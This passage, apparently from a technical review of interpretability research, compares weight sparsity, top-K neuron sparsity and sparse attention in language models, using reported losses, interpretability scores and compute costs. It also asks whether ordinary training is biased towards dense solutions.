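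A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Skipping the zeros could in principle save computation, but graphics processors are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The chip can't make good use of the faster circuits when the nonzero weights are scattered at random.

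Any zero weight might become nonzero again during training, so the procedure calculates a gradient and keeps Adam's running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues found that discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse. Many neurons also die during training, which wastes part of the model.

Better software could reduce the compute required, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not make this kind of sparsity as efficient as dense computation. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models instead, or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

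The models are also difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this limit and the cost of training as unsolved problems.

### Limiting active neurons instead

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons and left the weights unrestricted. In each feed-forward layer, the K neurons with the largest outputs on a token stay active, and the rest output zero. This limit is exact, unlike the sparsity that arises in ordinary transformers without a constraint.

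The experiment used 35 five-layer models trained on short children's stories. The models covered seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and each width was trained with limits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 active neurons and with no limit. All runs used the same random seed, the same data in the same order and the same number of training steps. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 are active on each token.

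To score a neuron, a language model read passages that activated it strongly and wrote a description. It then used the description to decide which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. The score is its average accuracy over 100 random neurons, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
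| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Limiting the number of active neurons raised the score more than widening the model did. Making the dense model 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.10, and limiting the wide model to 8 active neurons raised it by another 0.20. The gain from width is also less certain, because the uncertainty ranges of the narrowest and widest dense models just touch.

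A sparse model needs more neurons to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the trade with a formula:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width divided by 256. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Compared with having no limit at all, the price is higher. The sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss, and eight times as many feed-forward weights.

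Very wide models also left some neurons unused. In the main model, 3.5% were dead, even though the researchers regularly gave inactive neurons new random weights. Doubling the width while keeping the limit at 8 raised the share to 22.9%.

Small groups of neurons could reproduce many of the main model's predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but 11 feed-forward neurons switched off, the probability was about 95% of its original value. Switching off just those 11 reduced it to about a fifth of the original. For some other words, switching off a small circuit did much less damage, so the model must have had other ways to make the same prediction. The researchers did not run this test on the dense models.

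### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to study what happens when a layer has fewer neurons than it needs. They took one of its feed-forward layers, with 8,192 neurons, and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce its outputs. The copy was close, with a normalised squared error of 7.8%.

They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a particular sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to each dense neuron. For example, one dense neuron combined body parts after "own"; verbs after "they"; "again" or "in" after "together"; and expressions of time after "upon".

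The figure of 150 follows almost directly from the other numbers. If each of 8,192 sparse neurons links to 20 dense neurons, there are 163,840 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The figure of 20 is more informative because it means that each sparse neuron's role went to a limited group of dense neurons instead of being spread over the whole layer.

This fits the superposition account. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with about 0.15 for a shuffled control.

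The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons for the same reason. The dense layer was trained to imitate a layer whose features were already separate, not to predict text. It had only an eighth as many neurons as that layer, so some mixing was hard to avoid. A useful control would be a dense copy with 8,192 neurons. If its neurons also mixed features, a shortage of neurons could not be the only cause.

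### A sparser solution in a model of the same size

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started from trained models, so the sparse and original versions can be compared at the same size. They made attention sparse by reducing the number of links through which one token receives information from another.

Their method adds a gate to each link and continues training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The loss has to stay near a target. If it falls below the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and if it rises above, the pressure eases. The results were:

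| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. Circuits for particular tasks needed as few as a quarter of the attention heads and a hundredth of the connections between components. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant.

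However, the open links change from one input to the next, so this is closer to activation sparsity than to sparse weights. Ordinary attention also gives every available link a positive strength, so the original models could have made most links very weak but could not have closed any completely.

### Whether ordinary training missed an equally good solution

In these small language models, sparse solutions exist with the same loss as dense ones, and ordinary training did not find them. It is tempting to conclude that training has a bias towards density. But showing this would take equally good solutions in the same network, and most of these comparisons changed either the network or the loss:

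| Comparison | Size or computation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse and dense weights (Gao and colleagues) | Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Comparable |
| 8 active neurons and no limit (Korznikov and colleagues) | Sparse model has 8 times as many neurons per layer | Comparable |
| The same pair at equal width | Same number of neurons and training steps | Lower in the dense model |
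| Attention before and after closing links (Draye and colleagues) | Same model, with added gates and further training | Slightly higher when sparse |

The difference in size can be very large. Drori's dense model has a width of 128 and 1.4 million weights. Dividing the number of nonzero weights in each sparse model by their share of the total gives these approximate sizes:

| Width | Nonzero weights | Share nonzero | All weights | Compared with the dense model |
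|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.5 million | 1 in 64 | 32 million | 23 times |
| 3,072 | 1.3 million | 1 in 200 | 260 million | 186 times |
| 4,096 | 0.9 million | 1 in 500 | 450 million | 321 times |

All three have fewer nonzero weights than the dense model, but their solutions use many more neurons, so they can't simply be copied into it. When a network has no room for a solution, a bias in training can't be the reason it doesn't learn that solution.

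A wide network can represent the sparse solution, but it can probably also represent denser ones with lower loss. Gao and colleagues lowered the loss by allowing more nonzero weights in a model of the same size, and Korznikov and colleagues lowered it by removing the limit on active neurons. Ordinary training could therefore move away from a sparse solution simply because a denser one has a lower loss, even without a bias among solutions with equal loss.

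Korznikov and colleagues trained their sparse and dense models of equal width for the same number of steps on the same data, so the difference in how interpretable the neurons are comes from the sparsity limit, not from longer training. However, the dense model has the lower loss in this comparison.

Researchers could separate a bias from a difference in loss by training one of the wide networks without any limit, stopping when it reaches the sparse model's loss, and then pruning it. If the remaining core had many more weights than the sparse solution, training would have produced a dense solution even though an equally good sparse one existed. The digit experiments come closest to this test so far, because the cores that Schoots and colleagues measured were far larger than Zhao's sparse solution, though the networks differed somewhat.

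For language models, the work on attention is the best evidence, because the network stays almost the same and the loss hardly changes. It suggests that ordinary training spreads information over many more attention links than the task needs, but we can't tell from it whether the same is true of weights.

Even with dense weights, an ordinary model can use relatively few neurons for a particular prediction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues compared the feed-forward neurons of language models with features from sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's activity into a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. They found that the computation could be described as sparsely with neurons as with these features.
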